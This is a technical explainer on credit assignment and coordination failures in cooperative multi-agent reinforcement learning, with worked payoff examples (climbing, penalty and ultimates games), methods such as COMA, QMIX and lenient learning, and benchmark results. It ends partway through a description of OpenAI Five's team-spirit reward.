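In the engage game with a shared reward, the team's heroes each get 10 if both attack, −4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Suppose both have learned to hold back. A hero that tries attacking gets a difference reward of −4 − 2 = −6, compared with 0 for holding back. This credit is correct, because attacking alone lowered the reward by 6. Each hero would gain 8 if both attacked, but a method that changes one agent's action at a time gives neither a reason to start.

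This proof covers a single decision. Over a longer game, summing difference rewards can change which actions an agent prefers, because its earlier actions affect the situations in which the later default actions apply. COMA avoids this problem because its critic estimates the whole future return and it subtracts the baseline only once for each decision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to repair bad joint habits by changing the values themselves. They replace each joint value Q with

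exp(α(Q − Q_current)) / β,

where Q_current is the value of the joint action that the agents currently favour, α controls how far the method stretches the gaps between values, and β keeps the numbers manageable. In the engage game with a shared reward, a hero normally needs a 30% chance of support before attacking pays. With α = 0.5, the altered values favour attacking once the chance is about 2%.

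Chen and colleagues prove that agents can reach the best joint action in this way, but they assume there is only one. The ultimates game has two, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The exponential also magnifies the critic's errors, so it could push agents towards a joint action whose value the critic overestimates.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on game theory, divides the whole team reward among the agents. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order. Each gets credit for how much the score changes when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

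φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

Here n is the number of agents, the sum runs over every group C that leaves out agent i, and v(C) is what that group would score without the others.

Suppose both heroes fire, and each counts as holding until it joins. The first to join raises the score from 0 to 10, and the second lowers it to 4. Each hero joins first in half of the orders, so each gets an average credit of (10 − 6)/2 = 2. The credits add up to the team's 4 points.

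This division may be fair, but it would be a poor reward to learn from here. When its teammate fires, a hero gets a credit of 2 for firing and 0 for holding. A hero that maximised its Shapley credit would therefore fire, and the team would lose 6 points, because half of the credit comes from a hypothetical fight in which the hero is alone. Difference rewards avoid this mistake by comparing the hero's actions only given what the teammate actually did.

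The calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because five agents can join in 120 different orders and ten agents in more than 3.6 million. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces the work by sampling. Zhao and Xie argue in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this approximation loses some of the Shapley value's properties, such as symmetry, which guarantees equal credit for equal contributions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues write in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that another Shapley-based method assumes an overseer with a global view who puts the agents in order, and that such an overseer is often unavailable in practice.

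### Adding up individual values

Value decomposition doesn't calculate credit for each action separately. Instead, it trains one small value network per agent and requires their outputs to combine into a good prediction of the team's return. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition network, or VDN, simply adds them:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

Training adjusts every agent's network to reduce the error in the total. During play, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own network, and together these actions give the highest total.

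Value decomposition works well when agents contribute separately. In Fetch, the two agents received only a team reward, but their learned values largely separated their contributions. An agent's value would jump when that agent was about to make a delivery. Across seven tasks with ten training runs each, Sunehag and colleagues found that networks with value decomposition clearly did better than independent learners or a single controller over all joint actions.

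In the ultimates game, the values don't add, because one hero's shot raises the team's reward by 10 if the other hero holds and lowers it by 6 if the other fires. Suppose the heroes try all four combinations equally often. Firing then earns (4 + 10)/2 = 7 on average, and holding earns (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The additive fit with the smallest squared error gives each hero a value of 4 for firing and 2 for holding.

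| | Actual reward | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both fire** | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **One fires** | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| **Neither fires** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each hero prefers to fire, so the pair chooses the wasteful outcome. The network predicts 8 points and the team gets 4.

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives the general formula for such fits and interprets it as an implicit form of difference reward. If the agents chose their actions independently during data collection, the fit ranks each agent's actions by their average result over the teammates' actions in the data.

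The ranking therefore depends on how often the heroes fired in the data. Firing ranks higher if they fired less than 62.5% of the time, the game's reliance threshold, and holding ranks higher if they fired more often. Two identical heroes that learn only from recent fights can alternate, both firing until holding ranks higher, then both holding until firing does. If one switches before the other, they can settle into roles.

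### Monotonic mixing

*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the individual values and can use the full state of the game during training. Its one restriction is that raising an agent's value must never lower the total:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Each agent can still choose its action separately during play, because the action it values most is part of a joint action with the highest total. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a monotonic network can represent some games that VDN cannot. For example, suppose an enemy dies only when both heroes fire, so the team scores 10 if they both fire and 0 otherwise. A monotonic network can fit these rewards exactly, unlike VDN's sum.

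The restriction rules out games in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. In the ultimates game, firing is better than holding if the teammate holds, and worse if the teammate fires. With equal weight on all four combinations, the best monotonic fit gives 0 to "neither fires" and 8, the average of 4, 10 and 10, to each of the others, so a wasted ultimate gets the same value as a clean kill. To separate "neither fires" from the rest, each hero's network must assign a higher value to firing than to holding, so both heroes fire, even though the other two outcomes are tied with that one.

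*MAVEN* (2019) notes that agents can still choose well when the fit is poor. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a game with a reward of 1 if two agents match and 0 if they don't. One of the best monotonic fits values one matching outcome at 1 and every other outcome at a third. The values are wrong, but agents that follow them match every time.

In other games, QMIX can undervalue the best joint action. In a game with three actions for each agent, one joint action yields a reward of 8, the outcomes in which only one agent does its part yield −12, and the rest yield 0. Rashid and colleagues show that QMIX's best fit assigns −12 to the joint action worth 8, even with perfect data on every outcome. Raising that estimate would make the network fit several other outcomes worse. More exploration doesn't necessarily help, since it can put more weight on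 those other outcomes. *MAVEN* proves that in some games with a fixed training time, a higher exploration rate makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action.

### Richer factorisations

Rashid and colleagues respond by giving less weight to errors on inferior joint actions. They use a second network with no monotonic restriction to estimate which joint actions are good. They prove that the best joint action gets the highest value if errors on the others have a small enough weight, though other joint actions can still tie with it.

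The ultimates game produces such a tie. With a weight of 1 on the two best outcomes and 0.1 on the other two, the best monotonic fit gives a value of about 9.7 to every outcome in which someone fires, including both at once, and the heroes still both fire.

Rashid and colleagues also discuss QTRAN and QPLEX, which can represent more kinds of games. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value and trains a sum of individual values to agree with it about the best action, but it has been hard to scale to StarCraft. QPLEX takes the value of the joint action in which every agent follows its own preference and subtracts a penalty for other joint actions. It can represent the ultimates game exactly. If hero 1 prefers to fire and hero 2 prefers to hold, the starting value is 10, and the penalties are 6 if both fire, 10 if neither does and 0 if they swap roles. This works only if the heroes already prefer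 different actions, and two copies of one network with identical inputs have identical preferences. Rashid and colleagues also found that QPLEX could struggle to learn a good policy in some environments.

Zhou and colleagues use a critic without the monotonic restriction and train each policy directly to increase the critic's estimated value. This lets their agents learn in games with several equally good solutions, but the agents need sustained exploration to avoid settling on a poor one. Fu and colleagues similarly argue that policy-gradient methods can be the better choice when a game has several best solutions. They prove that value decomposition can't represent one such game, the XOR game, in which two agents score only if they act differently.

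More flexible values don't cure overestimation, an error that grows with the team. Methods such as QMIX predict future returns by picking the joint action with the highest estimate, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, show that if the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average overestimate is at most

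σ√(2N ln|A|)

for N agents with |A| actions each. This limit is about 2.2 times as high for five agents as for one.

QSIM replaces the single highest estimate with a weighted average over joint actions in which at most one agent deviates from its preferred action. For five agents with ten actions each, that means 50 candidates instead of 100,000. The average gives more weight to actions whose effects are similar to those of the preferred one. Li and colleagues report better results when they add QSIM to several existing value-decomposition methods.

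### Credit at several levels

In 2017, COMA won between 81% and 87% of battles on three StarCraft maps, more than the other learning methods that Foerster and colleagues tested with the same limited view. On a fourth map it won 47%, while a simple hand-written script won 63%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because COMA never won more than 7% when Zhao and Xie tested it on 11 StarCraft II tasks in 2025.

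This gap needs explaining because MAPPO, one of the strongest methods in the same comparison, also subtracts a baseline that leaves the average gradient unchanged. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of the widely used algorithm PPO, and it compares the team's result with the average over all agents' possible actions. With perfect critics and small enough updates, both methods would move in the same direction on average, so the gap must come from errors in the critic, the remaining noise or the way PPO turns advantages into updates. One possible cause is that COMA relies on the critic's estimates for actions the agent did not take. Zhao and Xie instead cite a suggestion that COMA suffers from relative overgeneralisation, a tendency to settle for actions that work tolerably well whatever teammates do.

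Zhao and Xie's method, Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment (MACA), is based on the idea that different rewards take different numbers of agents to earn. In their example, a warehouse robot carries a backpack alone while helping two other robots carry a fridge. A baseline that varies one robot's action is suitable for assigning credit for the backpack, but the fridge requires varying all three robots' actions together.

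For each agent i, MACA combines three baselines into one advantage:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − (ψ₁b_all + ψ₂b_own + ψ₃b_group).

The first baseline, b_all, averages over every agent's possible actions, as in MAPPO. The second, b_own, averages over only the agent's own possible actions, as in COMA. The third, b_group, averages over the possible actions of the agent and the teammates most closely connected with it at that moment. MACA finds these teammates with an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each agent's information. The weights ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃ add up to 1 and change with the state of the game.

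If both heroes in the ultimates game fire half the time, a hero's b_own is 7 when its teammate fires, while b_all and b_group are both 6. With equal weights, a hero that fires along with its teammate gets an advantage of 4 − 6.33 = −2.33. All three baselines average over the agent's own action, so the earlier proof still applies. MACA can make learning less noisy, but its baselines can't by themselves change which action an agent prefers with the same teammates.

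The table shows the average share of battles won on five of the 11 tasks. PPO-Mix and PPO-Sum use the same training procedure as MAPPO but combine individual values the way QMIX and VDN do, respectively. The last four tasks come from SMACv2, the version of the StarCraft benchmark with random unit types and starting positions.

| Task | MACA | MAPPO | PPO-Mix | PPO-Sum | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
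| 5 v 6 Marines | 87.0% | 75.2% | 24.5% | 67.0% | 0.9% |
| 5 v 5 Protoss | 79.0% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 32.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 v 10 Protoss | 75.8% | 53.0% | 33.0% | 26.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 v 10 Terran | 75.0% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 33.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 v 10 Zerg | 62.9% | 39.8% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 1.0% |

On all six SMACv2 tasks, MACA beat its closest rival by 17 to 35 percentage points. On several of the older tasks, most of the stronger methods already won more than 90% of battles, so there was little room for improvement.

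Zhao and Xie also tested whether a more powerful critic alone explained the gain. With MACA's network but only MAPPO's baseline, agents won 55.8% of the 10 v 10 Protoss battles, close to MAPPO's 53.0%. The combination of baselines therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, although results for the version with only MAPPO's baseline varied widely across the five training runs. Agents using only COMA's baseline won almost no battles, even with MACA's network. But removing that baseline from MACA lowered the win rate from 75.8% to 61.9%, so it was useful alongside the others.

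### Keeping individual rewards

Many games could give each agent its own reward. Le and Ta argue that it is wasteful to add these rewards together and then train a network to separate them. But agents that learn only from their own rewards may neglect the team. OpenAI Five handled this trade-off with a setting called team spirit, which controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards.

Le and Ta's method keeps the rewards separate and uses a dependence graph to decide which ones each agent should learn from. The graph records which agents can affect each other's next state. One agent can also affect another indirectly, through a third. For agents j and i, the method finds the earliest time T at which j's current action could affect i. Agent j then ignores i's rewards before T and counts them afterwards.

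Suppose two heroes are on opposite sides of a map and neither can influence the other for at least ten seconds. The second hero's rewards during that time only add noise to the first hero's gradient estimate, so removing them doesn't change the average gradient if the graph is correct. The method becomes ordinary learning from individual rewards if no agents ever interact, and learning from the full team reward if they all affect each other immediately.

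Le and Ta calculate how much training data this could save. In their upper bound for N agents, the saving reaches a factor of about N when the agents never interact and disappears when every agent constantly affects every other. The method should therefore help most when a team is spread across a map, and little in a team fight, where two heroes with ultimates can affect each other at once.

Most games don't come with the graph, so Le and Ta's agents learn an approximate one. One network predicts agent j's action from j's own state. A second network also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the second network predicts the action noticeably better, j's action probably affected i, and the method connects the two agents in the graph.

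Le and Ta tested this in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents collect items and may need to work together to pick one up. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, with two versions of PPO as the underlying algorithm. One of them, IPPO, trains a separate critic for each agent.

| Algorithm | Individual rewards | Team reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
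| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graph did almost as well as one that Le and Ta built by hand from the distances between agents. It did not improve results on SMAClite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft challenge. Le and Ta suggest two reasons the method can fail. It assumes an agent can tell from its own local state who might affect it, and it accounts for the effects of teammates' actions but not of their positions and condition. For example, a unit standing in a path could block its teammates without the graph showing a connection.

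## Why do agents that learn side by side often settle for playing safe?

Even an agent that gets accurate credit can learn to play safe. If it judges actions by their average results while its teammates are still exploring, it will drop an action that works only when a partner matches it, before the partner has learned to do so.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier designed the standard example, the climbing game. Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time. Agent 1 chooses the row of the table, agent 2 chooses the column, and both receive the number in that cell.

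| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both choose a. But suppose agent 2 is still exploring and picks each action a third of the time. Agent 1's average rewards are then

a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33

b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67

c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67.

The action that could earn 11 has the worst average. Agent 2 averages −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 against a random partner, so it also prefers c.

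As the agents explore less, they first settle on c together, for a reward of 5. Agent 1 then finds that b earns 6 while its partner plays c, and switches to b. Agent 2 follows, because b now earns it 7 instead of 6. Both then stay on b, since an agent that moves to a alone gets −30. Suppose each agent still explores in 10% of rounds, picking one of the three actions at random. When an agent tries a, its partner also plays a only once in 30 attempts on average, and the average reward for a is −27.6.

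Claus and Boutilier prove that learners of this kind almost surely reach an equilibrium if they reduce their exploration in a suitable way. That equilibrium may not be the best one, and each step toward it takes longer than the last because the agents explore less and less.

*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) calls this failure relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their action in it does better with arbitrary partners than their action in the best equilibrium. If agent 2 plays a with probability p and splits the rest equally between b and c, agent 1 should choose a only when p is above the reliance threshold of 0.61. A partner that explores at random plays a with probability 0.33, so agent 1 does better by avoiding a.

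Wei and Luke note that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. Suppose two agents have two actions each, share a reward and treat their partner's choice as random. Each agent has an average advantage from playing its part of the best joint action, and the two advantages add up to the best joint action's reward minus the reward when both agents choose their other action. This sum is positive, so at least one agent is drawn towards the best outcome. The engage game has only two actions and can still teach both heroes to hold back, but it rewards each hero separately.

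### Knowing the payoffs is not enough

The agents in this example are independent learners, which store one value for each of their own actions. Claus and Boutilier compared them with joint-action learners, which see what their teammate did after each round. A joint-action learner stores a value for every combination of actions and counts how often its teammate has chosen each one. It then values its own action a as

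EV(a) = Σ Q(a, b) × Pr(b),

where the sum runs over the teammate's actions b, Q(a, b) is the learned reward for the combination and Pr(b) is how often the teammate has played b.

In the climbing game, a joint-action learner can know that the team earns 11 when both agents play a and still value a at −6.33, because its teammate has played a only a third of the time. In a simple game with two actions per agent, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners. A centralised critic that assigns counterfactual credit has the same weakness, since it also judges each action given what the teammates actually do.

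Joint-action learners can, however, use what they know to explore better. Claus and Boutilier tested this in the penalty game, where each agent again chooses a, b or c. Each gets 10 if both choose a or both choose c, 2 if both choose b, a penalty k if one chooses a and the other c, and 0 otherwise. With k = −10, ordinary exploration sometimes led to 10 and sometimes to 2. Agents that rated each action by its best possible result did poorly, since a and c looked equally good and they couldn't agree on one. Agents that multiplied that best result by the estimated chance of a matching choice reached 10 every time.

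### Five coordination problems

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, distinguish five problems that can stop independent learners from coordinating.

The Pareto-selection problem occurs when a game has several best solutions, but agents who aim for different ones miss them all. In the penalty game, the best solutions are for both agents to play a or for both to play c. If one plays a and the other plays c, they receive the penalty k. The ultimates game has the same problem.

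The climbing game also shows non-stationarity. Agent 1 earns 6 for playing b while agent 2 plays c, 7 once agent 2 switches to b, and −30 if agent 2 switches to a.

In the alter-exploration problem, a teammate tries out another action without changing its policy. Two agents that have found the reward of 11 can lose it if one explores and both get −30, because the other then rates action a as bad and stops choosing it. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 10%, that is 19% for two agents and 41% for five.

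Stochasticity means the game itself is random. In one variant of the climbing game, when both agents play b, they earn 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. If agent 2 plays b and gets 0, it can't tell whether it was unlucky or agent 1 played c.

The fifth problem is the shadowed equilibrium. One joint action shadows another when the worst payoff from departing alone from the first is higher than the worst payoff from departing alone from the second. In the climbing game, an agent that departs alone from two c's earns at least 0, while one that departs alone from two a's can earn −30. Two c's therefore shadow two a's, even though two c's are not an equilibrium.

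Relative overgeneralisation occurs when shadowing affects agents that learn from average rewards. The other problems make it worse, because teammates' exploration causes mismatched actions and random rewards hide the cause of the mismatches. Pareto-selection is different because it can occur even in a game with no safe action. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, use a shorter list of problems and prove that removing them all is enough for agents to coordinate. The agents' separate choices must fit together if each agent responds well to its teammates, no worse action hides the best joint action, and only one joint action is best.

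Matignon and colleagues show that a penalty for mismatched actions can lead agents to play safe in a game with several stages. One agent decides whether to take a safe route worth 7 or enter a state where both agents must choose the same action to earn the best reward. With no penalty for a mismatch, ordinary independent learners took the better route in all 200 trials. With a penalty of −100, they played safe in 94% of trials.

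### Ignoring bad results

An ordinary independent learner, in a game with a single round, moves the value of an action towards each reward r it receives:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)],

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The simplest remedy for relative overgeneralisation is to remember only the best reward for each action:

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r).

Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning from 2000 works this way. In the climbing game, agent 1's values for a, b and c become 11, 7 and 5, so it chooses a, as does agent 2. To solve the Pareto-selection problem, each agent also keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher value. In the penalty game, if two agents first earn 10 by both playing a, they both switch to a, and they keep it when c later earns 10 because that value is no higher.

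This method provably finds the best policies in cooperative games without randomness. In Matignon and colleagues' tests on the climbing game, it succeeded in 100% of trials, compared with 16% for ordinary Q-learning. But when the reward for both agents choosing b was randomly 14 or 0, it succeeded in only 7%, because the agents kept the 14 as their estimate and ignored the zeros.

A forgiving, or optimistic, agent can't tell a teammate's mistake from a bad gamble. In a pursuit game, two predators had to catch a prey together, and both lost 50 points if one attacked without support or they ended up in the same square. Matignon and colleagues counted 6,109 such penalties for optimistic predators over the last 1,000 trials, compared with 2,325 for ordinary learners, although the optimistic predators still caught more prey.

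Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. It learns from bad results, but more slowly than from good ones:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)] if r ≥ Q(a),

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β[r − Q(a)] if r < Q(a), with β < α.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, when its partner plays randomly, agent 1's values settle near 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, so a now has the highest value. But if both agents keep playing b, which pays them either 14 or 0, they come to value it at about 12.7, more than the 11 they could earn from a.

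No fixed ratio of the two learning rates avoids both errors, because β must be below about 0.14α for both agents to rank a highest while their partners act at random, but above 0.27α to keep the gamble's value below 11. Agents can still succeed with a good exploration schedule or some luck, and hysteretic learners succeeded in 82% of Matignon and colleagues' trials with the gamble. When every joint action had random rewards, hysteretic learners never found the best one.

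Another remedy uses how often an action achieves its best result. If F is that frequency, recursive FMQ values an action at

E(a) = (1 − F) × average reward + F × best reward.

The method values an action by combining its average reward with its best reward, which gets a weight of F, the fraction of the time it occurs. If two agents always play action b, which yields 14 or 0, they get 14 half the time, so b is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5. If they always play action a, they get 11 every time, so a is worth 11. The method also resets F to 1 whenever an action earns a new best reward, so both agents switch to a the first time they earn 11 together. It solved the version with one gamble in 100% of trials and the fully random version in 58%. In a penalty game for five agents with random rewards, it succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 56% for hysteretic learners and 10% for ordinary ones.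 This version of the method handles only games with a single state.

### Forgiving less over time

Lenient learning makes an agent forgiving at first and stricter as it gains experience. Wei and Luke give each action a temperature T that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent uses that action. If the reward is at least as high as the current value, the agent learns from it as usual. If the reward is lower, the agent learns from it only with probability

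1 − e^(−1/(θT)),

where θ controls how long the forgiveness lasts. With θ = 1, the agent learns from about 2% of bad results at first, 39% after about 640 uses of the action and 86% after about 920. By then its teammate has probably stopped acting at random, so a low reward says more about the action itself.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on three versions of the climbing game, after tuning its settings for each version. The table shows how often the agents learned the best joint action.

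| Rewards | Ordinary | Optimistic | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | 16.6% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| **Random for two b's** | 18.2% | 28.2% | 74.5% | 99.3% |
| **All random** | 17.6% | 38.7% | 25.6% | 90.2% |

Of these four, only lenient learning did well throughout, but the tuning matters. Wei and Luke set θ to 10 million for the fixed rewards, 1,000 for the version with one gamble and 10 for the fully random version. At those settings, an agent uses an action about 4,000, 2,200 and 1,200 times, respectively, before it learns from most of its bad results. Agents in an unfamiliar game wouldn't know in advance how much to blame each other for bad results.

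In another of Wei and Luke's games, chance determined which state came next, and relative overgeneralisation arose only through later rewards. Lenient learners found the best policy in 73% of runs and ordinary learners in 53%. Hysteretic and optimistic learners, which are also forgiving, did worse than ordinary learners, succeeding in only 27% and 23% of runs.

### Discarding failed attempts

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) turns the climbing game into a longer task for neural networks. Two firefighters pick up equipment, walk to a fire and put it out together. They earn 0.8 if both use explosive devices, 0.6 if both use extinguishers and 0.4 if both use fire blankets. If one uses an explosive device and the other an extinguisher, they earn −1, because flying debris hits the agent with the extinguisher. A fire blanket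 protects its user, so it is the safe choice.

In one layout, the firefighters collected their equipment in a shared area, where each could see what the other picked. In a second layout, they chose in separate rooms. Hysteretic learners that were only slightly forgiving, with β at 70% or 90% of α, learned the best policy in many runs of the first layout but only twice in the second. In the shared area, an agent that sees its partner take an explosive device can take one too, without guessing.

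When the firefighters chose in separate rooms, lucky rewards misled lenient learners that stayed forgiving for long, but a period of poor coordination could push them back to a safe choice if they became strict quickly. Ten wandering civilians who blocked the way made such periods more common by changing how long each route took and making the agents' value estimates fluctuate.

Palmer and colleagues' own method decides which whole episodes an agent should learn from. For each type of equipment u, the agent keeps an interval from r_min to r_max. The upper end is the highest total reward R that the agent has earned with that equipment. The lower end starts at the same value and gradually falls, but only after episodes with a reward close to r_max. The agent stores an episode for training only if

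R ≥ max(r_min, mean(Rᵤ) − SD(Rᵤ)),

where Rᵤ is its list of recent rewards with that equipment and SD is the standard deviation.

Suppose two extinguishers earn 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Ideally, the interval for extinguishers covers 0 to 1, so the agent learns from both results and correctly estimates the average as 0.6. The −1 for a mismatch falls outside this interval, so the agent discards that episode. An optimistic learner would remember only the 1 and prefer extinguishers to explosive devices, which earn a steady 0.8.

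Agents using these intervals mostly learned to choose explosive devices in both layouts, though a couple of runs went wrong when the firefighters chose separately and all rewards were random. The method requires penalties for mismatches to be lower than the worst rewards for good coordination. It also requires a way to tell which episodes involve the same basic choice. Palmer and colleagues could check what equipment the agent had picked up, but a Dota 2 hero's decision to join a fight may be spread over many small movements.

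### Do popular benchmarks punish mismatches?

Independent learners often do well in larger games. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations and the team reward, though the agents shared network parameters. On one difficult map, these agents won 80% of battles. MAPPO, which trains a critic on the full state, had won none there in a concurrent paper's experiments. On another map, independent PPO won 60% and MAPPO won 9%.

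PPO uses clipping to limit how far a policy can change in one update. Without clipping, the independent agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and a lower learning rate didn't have the same benefit. Clipping may therefore help agents that learn together by keeping each one from changing its behaviour too abruptly.

These results led Schroeder de Witt and colleagues to ask whether relative overgeneralisation matters in practice. They suggest that a long battle can turn one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones, as happened when Palmer and colleagues' firefighters could watch each other choose. A StarCraft unit that attacks slightly early usually still does some damage, and its teammates can join in a moment later. But independent PPO did show relative overgeneralisation in a version of the Stag Hunt with a penalty of −2 for hunting alone.

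*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compares nine algorithms on 25 tasks. The table shows the best average scores of independent PPO and MAPPO on some of these tasks. Each episode of the climbing and penalty games lasted 25 rounds.

| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing game (maximum 275) | 175 | 175 |
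| Penalty game, k = 0 (maximum 250) | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty game, k = −25 (maximum 250) | 50 | 50 |
| Foraging, two agents needed for each item (maximum 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, 10 mixed units v 12 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots | 31.8 | 49.4 |

In the climbing game, a score of 175 means 7 points per round, the reward when both agents choose b. In the penalty game with no penalty (k = 0), all nine algorithms reached the maximum or came within a rounding error of it. At every penalty from −25 to −100, all nine converged on 2 points per round. Four of them trained centralised critics and two used value decomposition, so access to the whole team's information did not prevent relative overgeneralisation.

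Needing a partner isn't enough to make agents settle for playing safe. In foraging, two agents had to lift each item together, but one that arrived first could keep trying until the other came. Papoudakis and colleagues note that agents can do well in many foraging tasks just by going to food and trying to collect it. Centralised training helped more in the warehouse, where each robot saw only the 3-by-3 area around it and four robots could block one another in narrow passages.

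The type of independent learner also mattered. Independent Q-learning with a replay buffer scored only 0.7 in the tiny warehouse with four robots. The buffer stores past experience, and Papoudakis and colleagues point out that some of it dates from when teammates followed older policies. Independent PPO learns only from recent play, so its data match its teammates' current behaviour more closely.

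The good StarCraft results therefore show that independent learning can work when a failed attempt does little harm or teammates can still react. They are weak evidence that it would work for a Dota 2 ultimate, which a hero can waste in a moment.

Penalties can push agents towards safe choices even when their value estimates are perfect. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents on a grid got the highest reward by meeting at one location, but lost 10 if either strayed to a neighbouring one. Algorithms that maximised average reward often chose a less valuable location where mistakes brought smaller penalties. More data wouldn't have solved the problem, because the values in this test were exact. An optimistic version put most of its probability on the best location.

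*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guides exploration with separate, optimistic networks, which learn from high returns and ignore lower ones. Agents more often try the actions that these networks rate highly, so two agents are more likely to try their parts of a promising joint action in the same round.

### Crowding and unstable learning

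Independent learners can also fail even when mismatches carry no penalty. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi trained agents to reach a single goal on square grids 8 to 32 squares wide, with agents filling 3% to 50% of the squares. Each agent earned 1 point for arriving and lost 0.005 per step. Yamaguchi ran each of 19 combinations of grid width and agent density 50 times and measured how often all the agents arrived and how much the errors in their value estimates varied.

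Yamaguchi divides the results into three phases. On small grids with few agents, learning was stable and the whole team often reached the goal. In the fragile phase, coordination repeatedly broke down and recovered. In the jammed phase, which appeared on larger and more crowded grids, the whole team almost never arrived. The phase depended on more than the number of agents. Sixteen agents on a 16-by-16 grid soon learned to arrive at about the same time, while 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid kept losing and regaining their coordination.

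Yamaguchi attributes the fragile phase to kernel drift, a form of non-stationarity in which the likely results of an agent's moves change as its teammates learn. Drift weakened in the most crowded conditions, but the agents' updates became too noisy for them to recover.

When Yamaguchi removed each agent's identity from its inputs, the value errors stayed low and steady but the coordinated phase disappeared, so steady learning was not enough for coordination.

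The boundaries between the phases depend partly on how the phases are defined. Yamaguchi set the thresholds for success and stability at the 60th percentile of the experiment's own results, so a different set of grids would change the thresholds. The agents also shared one network and one replay buffer, which makes them less independent than the term "independent Q-learning" suggests.

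## What made agents play as a team in Dota 2 and Quake III?

Learners in the climbing game settle for a modest reward because their partners are unreliable while learning. Two projects in 2018 and 2019 nevertheless produced agents that attacked and defended together in commercial video games. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, two games to none in April 2019. DeepMind's agents beat experienced human players at capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a 1999 first-person shooter.

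Each OpenAI Five hero in Dota 2 trained beside copies of its own network, while DeepMind's Quake III agents had new teammates in every game. Both systems are now old, and both played restricted versions of their games. OpenAI Five, for example, could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes.

### Solo and team rewards

A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, and each OpenAI Five hero made about 20,000 decisions in that time. The final result is a poor guide to which decisions were good, so OpenAI also rewarded events during the game. Berner and colleagues list which rewards went to the whole team and which went only to the hero responsible. The table gives some of these rewards.

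| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, so the −0.6 penalty only reduces its total reward.

OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, so that the two teams could not both gain from the same situation. It also multiplied every reward except the one for the final result by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes earn far more reward late in a game than early on.

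### Team spirit

OpenAI then mixed each hero's reward with those of its teammates. If hero i earned a raw reward of ρᵢ and the five heroes averaged ρ̄, hero i received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

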